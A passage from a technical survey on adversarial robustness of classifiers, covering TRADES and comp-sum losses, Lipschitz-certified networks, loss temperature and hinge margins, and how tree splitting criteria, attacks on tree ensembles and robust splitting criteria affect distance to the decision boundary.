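Clean error is the share of unchanged inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change the classifier's answer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the standard adversarially trained network had a clean error of 12.75 per cent and a boundary error of at least 42.8 per cent, as measured with AutoAttack.

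TRADES gives each part its own term. For a network with class probabilities $p_k$, it minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean input. The second measures how far the attacker can move the network's probabilities from their clean values. It does not use the true label, so it also stabilises wrong predictions. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training, and raising $\beta$ puts more weight on stability. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, beating the runner-up by 11.41 per cent in average L2 perturbation size.

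The split is exact, but the TRADES objective has the same weakness as adversarial cross-entropy. In the two-example problem with $\beta=6$, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.57 at each example and 0.5 throughout the overlap has a loss of 0.62, while no constant classifier can get below 0.69. If the network's output slopes very slightly across the overlap, the attacker can flip the predictions for both examples, yet the slope adds almost nothing to the loss. TRADES lets developers balance accuracy against stability, but it does not guarantee the lowest adversarial error.

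Zhong's smooth adversarial comp-sum losses have a stronger theoretical basis. A comp-sum loss applies an increasing function to

$$u=\sum_{i\ne y}e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)}.$$

The function $\log(1+u)$ gives cross-entropy, and $u/(1+u)$ gives one minus the true class's probability. The adversarial version adds a smooth term that penalises how far an attacker can shift the differences between scores. Like TRADES, it combines a clean loss with a penalty on instability, but Zhong also derives consistency bounds for it.

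In Zhong's experiments, networks trained this way had higher clean and robust accuracy than a state-of-the-art version of TRADES in every setting. The robustness tests included AutoAttack and PGD on the margin loss, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation than it would be with PGD on cross-entropy alone. The result supports using the loss, but it doesn't show that consistency caused the improvement, since the two objectives also penalise instability in different ways.

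### The lowest loss that any classifier can reach

A developer whose adversarial training loss stops falling may want to know whether a better network would help. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) calculate the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve on a given dataset. The bound covers classifiers that assign class probabilities to inputs in any way, subject to a technical condition, so it also applies to every neural network.

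Earlier work had bounded the 0-1 loss. The new results cover convex losses in general and give tighter bounds for cross-entropy. In the two-example problem, the lowest 0-1 loss is 0.5. Since $-\log v$ is never less than $1-v$, the 0-1 result implies that cross-entropy is at least 0.5, but its actual minimum is 0.693.

For a finite dataset, the search over all classifiers becomes a convex problem with one unknown per example. The problem is hard to solve because it needs a constraint for every set of examples from different classes that the attacker could perturb into the same input. A developer can keep only the constraints that involve, say, two or three classes. The resulting bound is still valid but may be lower than the true minimum.

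If the training loss is close to the bound, a larger network or a better optimiser can't reduce it much further. A large gap is harder to interpret. When no two examples from different classes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the bound is zero, and a classifier can reach it by memorising the perturbation ball around each example, even if it would handle new inputs poorly. The bound is also on the loss rather than the adversarial error, and with cross-entropy the model with the lowest loss may not have the lowest adversarial error.

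García Trillos and García Trillos also work out what the best classifier looks like. Suppose the attacker has no fixed limit but pays $K$ times the distance moved. For cross-entropy, the optimal score for each class then has the form

$$\max_j\bigl(a_j-K\,\|x-x_j\|\bigr),$$

where the $x_j$ are the training examples of that class and the $a_j$ are constants. Each expression in brackets is a cone with slope $K$, and the maximum of several such cones is never steeper than $K$. The best scores against this attacker therefore satisfy a Lipschitz bound, which developers can also build into a network directly.

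### From score margins to certified distances

If a classifier's score $f(x)$ has Lipschitz bound $L$, changing the input by L2 distance $r$ changes the score by at most $Lr$. With two classes, the prediction therefore stays the same as long as $Lr<|f(x)|$, so the distance to the decision boundary is at least $|f(x)|/L$, which is called the certificate.

With more classes, the difference between two scores is the dot product of the score vector and a vector with one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$, which explains the $\sqrt2$ in the general formula. Béthune and colleagues use a weaker version, in which each score separately has bound $L$. The difference can then shrink by up to $2Lr$, and the certificate is 29 per cent smaller.

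A certificate is useful only if $L$ is known and small. A linear layer stretches a change in its input by at most its largest singular value, and most common activation functions do not stretch it. A 1-Lipschitz network keeps every layer's bound at 1 throughout training, for instance by computing the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that never produces a singular value above 1. Calculating a certificate then takes one forward pass.

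Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary ResNet-56 around the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's score margin is 10.2 at the image, but it falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's prediction is certified not to change within a distance of 0.24, more than three times as far.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any decision boundary. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised.

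What the constraint limits is the size of the scores. Take two training examples with opposite labels at a distance $D$ from each other, with score margins $z_1$ and $z_2$. Their scores can differ by at most $D$, so

$$z_1+z_2\le D.$$

When a network's Lipschitz constant is capped, raising one margin eventually means lowering another. An ordinary network has no such cap, and Béthune and colleagues prove that driving its cross-entropy to zero makes its Lipschitz constant grow without bound. In a network they trained on MNIST, the largest singular value of any layer grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed around 99 per cent.

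A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every example a large margin, so the loss determines which examples get one. The steepness of cross-entropy and the point where hinge loss becomes flat therefore matter much more than in an ordinary network, which can rescale its scores to compensate.

Khan and colleagues' experiments suggest that controlling the network's slope matters more than the objective of the final layer. They combined ordinary and Lipschitz-trained networks with three kinds of final classifier: a linear one, a linear SVM, and one that compares features with learned prototypes of each class. On MNIST, PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.20 reduced the accuracy of every ordinary network to almost zero, including the one with the SVM, while the Lipschitz-trained network with prototypes kept an accuracy of 52.9 per cent. However, Khan and colleagues enforced the slope limit only at randomly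 sampled points, so these accuracies are not certified, and all three of their attacks used gradients.

### Temperature in cross-entropy

Béthune and colleagues add a parameter $\tau$ to logistic loss, which they call the temperature:

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-\tau z}\bigr).$$

For a 1-Lipschitz network, setting $\tau=8$ is equivalent to using ordinary cross-entropy and allowing a Lipschitz bound of 8. Brau and colleagues describe a version that divides the scores by the temperature, so a high temperature there corresponds to a low $\tau$ here.

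The temperature changes how much each example influences training. With $\tau=8$, an example on the boundary is weighted 28 times as heavily as one with a score margin of 0.5. With $\tau=0.25$, it is weighted only 7 per cent more heavily. A high $\tau$ therefore concentrates training on examples that are wrong or nearly wrong, while a low $\tau$ rewards extra margin almost equally for all examples. When Béthune and colleagues trained on two classes that each had a large cluster and a small one, low values of $\tau$ led the network to ignore the small clusters as if they were noise.

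They also trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with six values of $\tau$. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The certified columns include only test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificates are at least as large as the stated L2 distance, measured on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| $\tau$ | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | PGD at 108/255 |
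|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

The value of $\tau$ that gives the highest certified accuracy falls as the distance grows, from $\tau=2$ at the smallest distance to $\tau=1$ at the middle one and $\tau=0.5$ at the largest. Each halving of $\tau$ lowers ordinary accuracy by about 6 points. Most software uses $\tau=1$ by default, which Béthune and colleagues think is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for poor accuracy. They reached 88.2 per cent accuracy with a small network by tuning the loss and adding data augmentation.

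Lowering $\tau$ from 8 to 0.25 raises certified accuracy at 108/255 from 2.0 to 29.7 per cent, but accuracy under PGD falls from 38.8 to 35.1 per cent. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and PGD accuracy is an upper bound, so the true value lies between 2.0 and 38.8 per cent at $\tau=8$ and between 29.7 and 35.1 per cent at $\tau=0.25$. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from certificates that are closer to the true boundary distance, rather than from a boundary that is further from the data.

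With less training data, a high $\tau$ also loses its advantage in ordinary accuracy. When only 2 per cent of the training set was used, accuracy was 37.8 per cent with $\tau=8$ and 38.5 per cent with $\tau=1$.

The final temperature seems to determine much of what the network learns. Béthune and colleagues trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, starting one at $\tau=1$ and the other at $\tau=4$, then moving both to $\tau=2$. Both were about 77 per cent accurate and they gave the same answer on 93.5 per cent of the validation images, so they shared many of their mistakes.

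### Hinge margin and the Wasserstein limit

Hinge loss has a similar parameter, the margin $m$:

$$\max(0,\,m-z).$$

In a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, an example with zero hinge loss has a certificate of at least $m$, so $m$ is a target distance in the same units as the input. For networks with more classes and a Lipschitz bound of $L$, Brau and colleagues set $m=\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ to aim for a certificate of $\varepsilon$.

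If $m$ is too large for every example to reach it, the loss has to favour some examples over others. Suppose the data lie at four points on a line, with positive examples at 0 and 2 and negative examples at 1 and 3. Each outer point holds 30 per cent of the data, and each inner point holds 20 per cent. The table gives the scores that minimise hinge loss among all 1-Lipschitz functions, and the percentage of data correctly classified and certified at three distances.

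| $m$ | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy | Certified at 0.4 | Certified at 0.7 | Certified at 1.4 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, −0.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.70 |

As $m$ rises, the margin shrinks for the inner points and grows for the more numerous outer ones. Above $m=1$, the function misclassifies the inner points. The classifier in the last row has the largest average margin and is the only one with any certified accuracy at 1.4, but it misclassifies 40 per cent of the data even though the classes are separable.

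Once $m$ exceeds every score margin that the function produces, hinge loss is simply $m-z$, and minimising it means maximising the average score margin. Cross-entropy has the same limit at low temperatures, because

$$\log(1+e^{-\tau z})\approx\log 2-\frac{\tau z}{2}$$

when $\tau$ is small. With equally large classes, the largest average margin that a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. This is the average distance that examples of one class would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. In the example it is 1.4.

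Béthune and colleagues call a classifier that reaches this maximum "optimally robust", meaning that it has the highest average certificate when certificates for wrong predictions count as negative. This measure differs from robust accuracy. They prove that a Wasserstein classifier's error can be arbitrarily close to 50 per cent even when the classes do not overlap.

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss, introduced by Serrurier and colleagues, combines this objective with hinge loss:

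$$-z+\alpha\max(0,\,m-z).$$

With $\alpha=0$, the loss maximises the average margin, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches hinge loss. In the four-point example with $m=0.5$, the best function switches from the one in the last row to the one in the first as $\alpha$ passes 0.5. With more varied data, the change would be more gradual.

At the other extreme, the signed distance function has the best certificates of any 1-Lipschitz classifier with maximum accuracy. Its score is the distance to the ideal decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so its certificates are exact. Gradient attacks on it are as effective as they can be, because a single gradient step of the right length reaches the boundary. This doesn't make it less robust, since no attack can succeed with a smaller change.

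Béthune and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, hinge and HKR loss, varying each loss's parameters. For all three losses, changing the parameters traded ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy along a curve. On Fashion-MNIST, larger networks shifted this curve outwards, improving both. A fair comparison of two losses therefore needs the whole curve for each, as with weight penalties in linear models.

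The experiment with random CIFAR-100 labels shows how much the loss can affect certificates on the training data. Two networks with the same architecture memorised almost every label. With cross-entropy at $\tau=256$, 38.2 per cent of the training images were robust at 36/255, compared with 91 per cent with HKR loss and $m$ set to 36/255. On new images, both networks had an accuracy of 1 per cent, the same as guessing, and a robust accuracy of zero.

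### Newer losses and unsound certificates

Recent losses are designed to use the limited margin only where it helps. GloRo adds an output to the network, equal to the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The top class beats this output exactly when the prediction has a certificate of at least $\varepsilon$. EMMA adjusts the required lead according to which class is currently closest, so the network does not use margin on classes that pose no threat. Logit annealing reduces the reward for examples whose margins are already well above the target.

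Training data also make a large difference. Brau and colleagues report that adding images from generative models has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. They cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. Comparisons of losses therefore need to use the same data, since extra images could easily outweigh a better loss.

The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 reaches 74 per cent robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images, but this accuracy was measured by attacking the network and is not certified. Certified training has so far worked mainly for convolutional networks. Ordinary attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable distances.

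Software errors can also make certificates wrong. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at an L2 distance of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's largest singular value, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early underestimates $L$ and overstates the certified distance. An estimate 10 per cent too low in each of ten layers would make the certified distance almost three times as large as it should be.

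## How splitting criteria place the boundaries of trees

A decision tree's scores have no finite Lipschitz bound, because they can change abruptly when an input crosses a threshold. An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on where the learning algorithm placed the thresholds, which it chose using a splitting criterion, usually Gini impurity or entropy.

### Impurity as a minimised loss

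Both criteria follow from losses that developers also use for neural networks. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the examples in a node are positive, and the tree has to give all of them the same probability $q$ of being positive. The average square loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2.$$

Its derivative is $2(q-p)$, so the best prediction is $q=p$, and the loss there is $p(1-p)$. Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice as large. The average cross-entropy is

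$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

This is also lowest at $q=p$, where it equals the node's entropy.

A split lets the tree make a separate prediction for each group, so the drop in size-weighted impurity equals the drop in training loss, up to a constant. Growing a tree with entropy therefore minimises cross-entropy on the training data one split at a time, and growing it with Gini impurity does the same for square loss, so switching a tree from entropy to Gini is like switching a network from cross-entropy to square loss.

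The same reasoning turns the 0-1 loss into a splitting criterion, the share of examples outside the node's largest class, but this criterion works badly for growing trees. For example, if a node has 80 positive and 20 negative examples, a threshold might separate 50 of the positives from everything else. The tree would still predict "positive" on both sides and make 20 errors, so the split doesn't reduce the 0-1 loss. It does reduce Gini impurity, from 0.32 to 0.24, because it leaves the negatives in a smaller group, where a later split may separate them. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* proves that a tree grown on the 0-1 loss stops at a node once no split changes the majority class on either side. With Gini or entropy, it stops only if every available split leaves both groups with the same class proportions as the node.

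### Where Gini and entropy disagree

Gini impurity and entropy can rank two splits in opposite orders, as the table shows for a node with 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Entropy is in bits, but the choice of logarithm base doesn't affect the ranking.

| Split | First group | Second group | Gini after split | Entropy after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 positive, 10 negative | 10 positive, 40 negative | 0.320 | 0.722 |
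| One pure group | 25 positive | 25 positive, 50 negative | 0.333 | 0.689 |

The algorithm picks the balanced split under Gini and the other one under entropy, because entropy is steeper when the smaller class's share of a node is near zero. In a node with 1 per cent of its examples in the smaller class, entropy is 8 per cent of its maximum and Gini only 4 per cent, so removing those last few examples reduces entropy more, relative to its maximum. The opposite tendency has also been observed, and neither always holds. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) cites Breiman's observation that Gini tends to produce purer nodes in practice, especially with more than two classes.

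The two criteria seem to disagree rarely. A user on the forum of RapidMiner, a data-mining tool, quotes a paper's conclusion that they disagree 2 per cent of the time, but admits to not having read the whole paper. A single figure can't hold for all data, since the rate depends on which splits are available. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* cites the view that the choice of criterion usually makes little practical difference, particularly with two classes.

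*CART-ELC* (2025) compares the criteria on six datasets, using trees whose splits can combine several features. Accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point on five datasets and by 1.7 points on the sixth, a housing dataset. Tree size differed more. On the housing data, the average size was 4.0 with Gini and 2.0 with entropy, and on a dataset of iris flowers it was 3.0 with Gini and 4.8 with entropy. Trees with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different boundaries, so comparing accuracy doesn't show whether one criterion gives more robust trees.

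### Why a wide gap earns nothing

Gini impurity and entropy depend only on how many examples of each class land in each group, not on how far the examples are from the threshold. Stretching or squashing a feature's scale without reordering its values changes neither the available groups nor their impurities.

A dataset of four positive and four negative examples shows the harm this can do. Feature A is 0.51 for every positive and 0.49 for every negative. Feature B is 0.9 for three of the positives and 0.1 for the other five examples. Before the split, the node has a Gini impurity of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit.

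| Feature | Groups | Gap between groups | Gini gain | Entropy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 positive; 4 negative | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 positive; 1 positive and 4 negative | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.549 |

Both criteria favour A, even though the gap in B is forty times as wide. We now assume an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.05.

| Tree | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One split, on A | 100% | 0% |
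| One split, on B | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Split on B, then on A in the mixed group | 100% | 37.5% |

The attacker can flip all eight predictions of the tree that both criteria choose. The tree with a single split on B makes one mistake, but the attacker can't cause any more. Starting with B is not enough to protect a tree, because a second split on A (last row) fixes the mistake but lets the attacker flip the predictions for all five examples in that group.

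On the same data, a support vector machine with a weight penalty would need a weight of 100 to give every example a score margin of 1 using A. Using B, it would need a weight of only 2.5, but one positive example would then have a hinge loss of 2. With the objective from the section on linear classifiers, the solution using B is better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0004. The penalty discourages separating the classes across a narrow gap, whereas the usual ways of regularising a tree, such as limiting its depth or setting a minimum number of examples per leaf, do not. For example, a tree limited to one split would still use A. Researchers have proposed splitting criteria that do account for how far an attacker can move an example.

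Tree software commonly places a threshold halfway between the two neighbouring training values, which gives the widest margin available on that feature. Using the midpoint helps less as the dataset grows. Across thousands of training images, a pixel may take nearly all of its 256 brightness levels, so any threshold on it is within about half a level of some training image's value.

### Input gradients and boosting gradients

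Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in the input space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. Whichever splitting criterion the developer used, the tree's output is constant inside each box, so the input gradient is zero there. The gradient is undefined on the edges where the output jumps. The same is true of a random forest, which combines the votes or probabilities of many trees trained on random samples of the data, because its output is also constant within boxes, though smaller ones.

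Gradient boosting trains many trees one after another and adds up their scores. The gradient in its name is the derivative of the loss with respect to the current score $f(x)$ of each training example, which the algorithm computes before training each new tree. For logistic loss, this derivative is the slope given earlier, $-1/(1+e^{z})$, multiplied by the label $y$.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −0.5 for a positive example with a score of 0, and −0.05 for one with a score of 3. The new tree is fitted to raise scores where this derivative is negative and lower them where it is positive. These derivatives don't help an attacker who needs to know how the score changes with the input.

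Boosting also changes the splitting criterion. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, adds up the first derivatives of the loss in each group to get $G$ and the second derivatives to get $H$. Without its regularisation terms, it looks for the split with the largest total of $G^2/H$ over the two groups. In the eight-point dataset, with every score at 0, the first derivatives are ±0.5 and the second derivatives are all 0.25. The total is 8 for feature A and 4.8 for feature B. These totals are in the same ratio as the Gini gains of 0.5 and 0.3, because this criterion is proportional to the Gini gain whenever all the scores are equal. Later trees give more influence to examples that the ensemble still gets wrong.

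A boosted tree classifier trained with logistic loss has the same objective as many neural networks, but like a tree split on Gini impurity, it has no useful gradient with respect to its input.

### Exact attacks on trees

An attacker who knows a single tree can calculate the exact distance from an input to the tree's decision boundary. For each leaf that predicts a different class, the attacker finds the nearest point in the leaf's box by moving each feature that lies outside the leaf's interval to the closest edge. The nearest of these points is the adversarial example that requires the smallest change to the input.

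In an ensemble, the attacker needs a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap and whose combined scores give the wrong class. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations, although most of their boxes don't overlap. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proved that even finding some input with a positive score is NP-complete. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into an ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition becomes a tree that outputs +1 if the input satisfies it and minus the number of trees if not. One failed condition outweighs all the others, so the ensemble's score is positive only if the input satisfies every condition.

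Practical ensembles may still be easy to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as an integer program, an optimisation problem where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each distinct question in the ensemble ("is this pixel below 0.2?") gets an unknown that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each leaf gets another unknown, which is 1 if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Some constraints keep the answers consistent, so that a pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.6. Others ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, the one that the answers lead to. A further constraint requires the scores of these leaves to add up to a total that gives the wrong class.

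The answers also determine how much the attack must change the input. Together they confine each feature to an interval, and the smallest change that brings a feature into its interval moves it to the nearest edge. A solver then searches for the answers that require the smallest overall change, discarding large groups of possibilities that can't beat the best solution so far. If it finishes, the result is the exact distance to the boundary. The method covers the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and the number of features changed, often called L0.

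Their faster method approximates only the L0 distance. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, and stops when the prediction flips. Trying every option separately would be slow, because an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 thresholds, and evaluating all the trees at each one would take 15 million tree evaluations per step. Symbolic prediction avoids this by going through each tree once with an input whose changed feature is still undecided. At each question, it follows both branches where possible, abandoning any branch that would require changing a second feature. At each leaf, it records which feature must change, to what range of values, and what the tree would then output. Combining these records across the trees gives the best single change.

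### Leaf-tuple search and label-only search

Exact solutions can take a long time on large ensembles. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) describe a faster search over combinations of leaves, which they call leaf tuples. The search starts from a random input that the ensemble misclassifies and lists the leaf that input reaches in each tree. It then considers tuples that differ in one leaf, keeps those whose leaves have overlapping boxes and whose prediction is still wrong, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It repeats this until no such change gets closer to the original input.

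Only trees with a box edge touching the current point can offer an improvement, which keeps the search small. On an MNIST ensemble of 400 trees, the search had about 368 neighbouring tuples to check per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

Label-only attacks such as SignOPT and HopSkipJump have no access to the leaves. Like the leaf-tuple search, they start from a misclassified input, but they use the labels of nearby points to work out how to move along the decision boundary towards the original input. A tree ensemble's boundary is made of steps, and reaching a corner closer to the original can require moving further away first. Label-only attacks tend to get stuck at these steps, while the leaf-tuple search can jump across a box. Cube, which uses the model's scores, randomly changes a few features at a time and keeps changes that lower the score margin.

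Zhang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on boosted ensembles trained in the ordinary way with XGBoost. The table gives the average L-infinity distance of the adversarial examples found, with features scaled between 0 and 1. The datasets are ordered by training set size.

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
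| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

An experimenter who used only HopSkipJump on MNIST would conclude that an attacker has to change pixels by about 30 brightness levels out of 255, when the exact answer is less than 4. Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem of flat outputs, but a weak one can overstate robustness as much as a stalled gradient attack. The leaf-tuple search came within 15 per cent of the exact distance on four of these six datasets, and its error was about twice as large on the two image datasets. It took 0.24 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program, and 0.036 seconds on HIGGS, compared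 with 52 minutes. Because the integer program is so slow, the exact averages for the last four datasets cover only 50 inputs rather than 500.

The distances are generally smaller on the larger datasets. This could be partly because the thresholds lie between training values that are closer together, but the datasets also differ in number of features, difficulty and the size of the ensembles trained on them.

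### Trees compared with other model families

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They attacked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and measured distances in all four norms.

| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
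| Random forest | 0.20% | Exact |
| Two sets of 30 linear classifiers, each scored by its maximum | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Approximate |

The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust in every norm, and tiny L1 or L2 changes to an input were enough to make them misclassify it. The kernel SVM seemed the most robust. The neural network and the sets of linear classifiers performed about equally well.

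The neural network and the SVM may be less robust than they appeared, because most of their figures come from gradient descent, which can stall, particularly with a Gaussian kernel. But the attacks on the trees, the logistic regressions and the sets of linear classifiers were all exact, so a difference in attack strength does not explain why the trees ranked poorly against the other two. Even plain logistic regression, with at least six times the trees' error rate, had a boundary further from the images than the trees did.

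XGBoost's usual objective for two classes is logistic loss, and scikit-learn's forests use Gini by default. If Kantchelian and colleagues kept those settings in their experiment, the two least robust models, the boosted trees and the random forest, had different objectives, while the boosted trees had the same objective as both logistic regressions. This suggests that the model family caused the difference in robustness, at least on this dataset. However, they tuned each model for accuracy, so differences in regularisation could also have contributed.

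One study found that logistic regression was considerably less robust with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, and attributed this to the large weights the L1 model puts on a few pixels. Trees may have a similar weakness, since each tree's output can jump when a single pixel crosses a threshold.

Neither random forests nor boosted trees consistently rank above the other. Zhang and colleagues measured exact L2 distances for both, again after ordinary training.

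| Dataset | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.280 | 0.402 |
| Diabetes | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.183 | 0.194 |
| MNIST, all digits | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.049 | 0.066 |

The forest's boundary was twice as far away on the diabetes data but less than half as far away on the full set of digits. The models differ in the number and depth of their trees and in how they combine them, as well as in their objective, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of using Gini.

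### Recent tests on tabular data

Developers mostly use tree ensembles on tables of measurements and categories rather than on images. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a label-only attack for such data. The attack ranks the features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and then changes the most influential ones. The paper reports the following success rates on the forest cover data.

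| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.6% |
| Random forest | 96.9% |
| XGBoost | 96.4% |
| Logistic regression | 95.7% |
| TabPFN | 95.4% |

TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on many tables that classifies new rows using labelled examples from the same table. The attack fooled all five models almost every time, so model family made little difference. But success rates this close to 100 per cent can't show which model's boundary is furthest from the data. To find out, an experimenter would need to report the smallest change that fooled each model, or lower the limit on the attack until the success rates differ.

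*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN on 49 datasets under nine conditions. Under the hub_poison condition, XGBoost's average score fell from 0.828 to 0.782, and TabPFN's from 0.854 to 0.828. TabPFN had the higher average in every condition, although in one the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The names of the conditions suggest corrupted training data and transformed features rather than a search for the smallest damaging change, so the results probably reveal little about how far inputs lie from each model's decision boundary.

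Attacks designed for images don't carry over easily to tables. *TabAttackBench* (2025) tests five attacks used on images, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, on 11 tabular datasets. All five follow gradients, so they don't work directly on trees. Categorical features cause another problem. The benchmark's Adult dataset has 6 numerical features and 8 categorical ones, and encoding each category as a separate 0-or-1 feature turns these 14 features into 105. Changing an encoded feature from 0 to 0.05 gives an input that matches no real record, and a tree that splits the feature at 0.5 would ignore the change anyway. Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program can rule out such inputs with one more constraint, which requires exactly one feature in each group of categories to equal 1.

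## Splitting criteria that anticipate perturbations

Gini impurity and entropy ignore the width of the gap around a threshold, but a developer can make either one take it into account by simulating an attack on every candidate split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, score a split only after an adversary has moved the training examples near the threshold to whichever side does the most harm. For a split on feature $j$ at threshold $t$, the robust score is

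$$\text{robust gain}(j,t)=\min_{\text{each example moves by at most }\varepsilon}\ \text{gain}(j,t),$$

where the gain is the drop in impurity. The algorithm picks the split with the highest robust gain and otherwise grows the tree as usual.

Each split tests a single feature, so only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on that feature can switch sides. In the eight-point dataset with features A and B, every example is 0.01 from the threshold on A. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the adversary can therefore put half of each class on each side, which reduces A's Gini gain from 0.5 to 0. No example is within 0.05 of the threshold on B, so B's gain stays at 0.3 and the tree now splits on B. Entropy leads to the same reversal, with gains of 0 for A and 0.549 for B.

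After the split on B, splitting the mixed group on A also has a robust gain of 0, so the algorithm does not make that split. Robust accuracy therefore rises from 0 to 87.5 per cent, but the tree now makes one mistake on the unchanged data.

### Calculating the worst case

Usually the adversary can move only some of the examples across the threshold. In the earlier node with 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the split that sends 45 positives and 5 negatives to the left lowers Gini impurity from 0.48 to 0.30. Suppose 15 of the positives on the left and 10 of the negatives on the right are close enough to the threshold to cross it. If they all do, the left group has 30 positives and 15 negatives, the right group has 30 positives and 25 negatives, and the impurity rises to 0.47, which eliminates almost all of the gain.

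The adversary does the most damage by making the fraction of positives that fall on the left as close as possible to the fraction of negatives that do. In the example, these fractions start at 75 and 12.5 per cent and end at 50 and 37.5 per cent. For single trees, Chen and colleagues search for the moves that bring the fractions closest together.

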